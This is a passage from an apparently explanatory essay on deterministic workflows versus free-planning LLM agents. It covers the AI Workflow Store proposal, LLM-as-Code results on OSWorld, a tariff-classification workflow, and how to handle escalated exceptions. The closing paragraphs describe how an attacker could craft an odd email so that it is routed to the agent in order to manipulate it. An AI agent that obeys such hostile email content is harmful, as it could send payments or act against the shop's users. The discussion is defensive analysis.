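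The AI Workflow Store, which Geambasu and colleagues proposed in May 2026, would do this for personal assistants on a large scale. A team of software agents, with help from human experts, would design workflows, test them, attack them and release them gradually. A shared library would store the finished workflows. When a user made a request, her agent would search the library for a matching workflow instead of inventing a plan.

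For the request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended, such a team might build a quite different product. A model would look for accommodation recommendations in incoming email and add a booking button to those that linked to a trusted site. Nothing would happen until the user clicked the button. A malicious email could at worst produce a misplaced button, though the model might still extract the wrong dates.

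If the library has no matching workflow, the strictest version of the proposal refuses the request or waits while the team builds one. Another version lets the agent chain existing workflows together, although nobody may have tested the combination. The most flexible version has an ordinary agent handle the request immediately while the team builds a workflow for next time. Geambasu and colleagues acknowledge that the current request then gets no more protection than it would from any other agent.

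The proposal rests on two hypotheses: that this engineering process would produce more reliable and secure systems than agents that plan as they go, and that enough users would share each workflow to cover its cost. The paper tests neither. The proposal also depends on running each workflow only on requests within the range its developers tested, so it faces the same out-of-scope problem that models handle poorly in the studies above. Geambasu and colleagues say that without good collections of designs and attacks, the team could build workflows "robust only to the narrow cases they can consider", which is very close to the historical objection to expert systems.

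### Keeping the loop in code

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for program control, arguing that it is a mistake to have a language model do work that code does perfectly, such as repeating a step or enforcing an order. In the paper's example, a system has to summarize eight web pages. A three-line loop visits all eight, while a model that chooses each step might visit the first twice or skip the fifth. A better model makes such mistakes less often, but they still accumulate over a long task. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) proposed a similar division between code and model.

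The argument shows that code can give a guarantee, but not how useful the guarantee is. If a model makes each of 50 such decisions correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets all of them right in about 95% of runs. The loop guarantees only that the program visits the eight pages on its list, so if the answer is on a ninth page, the program will always miss it.

The design is also more flexible than a fixed workflow. The program can let the model choose the next stage, or choose actions within a loop with a maximum number of steps. An agent can also propose a replacement for a faulty function, and the program adopts it only if it passes the existing tests. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research may suit an agent better, and limit their claim to work with a known structure.

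Their main test is OSWorld, in which systems operate a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a limit of 15 steps, their program completed 86.8% of the tasks. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps, and 80.4% for the strongest rival in the comparison. The results cover only three of OSWorld's categories: the Chrome browser, work across several applications, and the operating system.

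The lead is large, but putting control in code may not account for all of it. Qi and colleagues took the rival scores from the leaderboard and didn't test an agent loop with the rest of their own design. They also didn't remove parts of the system to see which ones helped. The result shows that a program built this way can perform very well on those tasks. The broader argument, that agent loops fail because of their architecture and better models won't fix them, remains untested.

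### Tariff codes as a favorable case

Customs classification suits a fixed path better than most office work does. The Harmonized System gives traded goods a code with at least six digits, arranged by chapter, heading and subheading. Its rules are public, and it covers unlisted goods with residual headings such as "other articles of plastics". In China, revisions usually come once a year, with some notices in between, so developers know when to update the system.

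Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a workflow of six fixed stages:

1. A model extracts the product's material, form and function.
2. Search software finds about 40 possible headings.
3. A model reduces them to about ten.
4. A model reads the notes for those chapters and keeps three.
5. A model chooses the six-digit subheading.
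6. A model ranks three final codes and quotes the rules behind them.

The fourth stage matters for products such as self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens. A model working in one pass often picks the residual plastics heading, but the rules give priority to the heading that specifically names self-adhesive plastic film. The workflow always loads those rules before it decides.

On 632 products, the first choice matched the published answer 75.0% of the time at four digits and 64.2% at six. The published six-digit code was among the final three in 78.3% of cases. Because the stages are separate, Zhang and colleagues could trace each of the 158 four-digit errors to the stage where it arose.

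| What happened to the right heading | Errors |
|---|---|
| The search never found it | 35 |
| The model dropped it when choosing about ten | 3 |
| The model dropped it when choosing three | 16 |
| The model kept it but preferred another | 102 |
| The final ranking overruled it | 2 |

The search missed 35 headings, and no later stage could go back and search again. But most errors came from misjudging headings the model had been given, so more freedom to choose the next step might not have helped with those.

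Some of the published answers may also be wrong. A language model and then a customs expert reviewed the 226 cases in which the workflow and the published answer disagreed at six digits. The expert judged that the rules better supported the workflow in 96 cases and the published answer in 34. Another 83 were borderline, and 13 had faulty data. Zhang and colleagues estimate a corrected accuracy of about 85.8% by counting the 96 and the 13 in the workflow's favor, but by their own counts the total is 515 out of 632, or 81.5%. The review is also one-sided because nobody rechecked the 406 cases in which the two agreed.

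Zhang and colleagues didn't run an agent on the same products with the same model. The best system in an earlier study reached 46.8%, but that was for ten-digit codes, which are harder. The case for a fixed path here rests mostly on the nature of the task. The workflow's accuracy is still too low for it to work without a customs officer, who can at least check the quoted rules.

### Are exceptions the wrong work for an agent?

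The refund shop has no such rulebook, so it might still want an agent for its exceptions. One objection is that exceptions are the hardest cases, and people are least likely to notice an agent's mistakes on them because nobody has prepared answers.

This has some merit. With the invented figures, the agent gets about 31% of escalated emails wrong, while the error rate among emails that pass the check is 3%. Its mistakes may also look convincing, as the drug-discovery agent's did. The most flexible version of the AI Workflow Store would give the least tested treatment to requests nobody prepared for.

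But an unforeseen email may still be easy to handle. Any employee could resolve the request about two broken orders, and a capable model probably could too.

Escalated errors are also easier to find, as long as the shop records which emails the check flagged. An employee who reads 50 of the agent's cases would expect to find about 15 errors, compared with one or two in 50 of the cases that the workflow finished. The mistakes least likely to be found are those made on the 18 unforeseen emails that passed the check and were logged as ordinary successes.

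The objection is therefore strongest when the agent closes a flagged case and the flag disappears. The shop can avoid that by having an employee approve the agent's proposals, or at least check a much larger share of them than of other cases.

Escalation also creates a security problem. Someone who wants to manipulate the agent can write an email strange enough to fail the checks, and the workflow will pass it to the agent. Hostile emails will probably make up a larger share of what the agent receives than of the whole mailbox, which is a good reason not to let that agent send payments.
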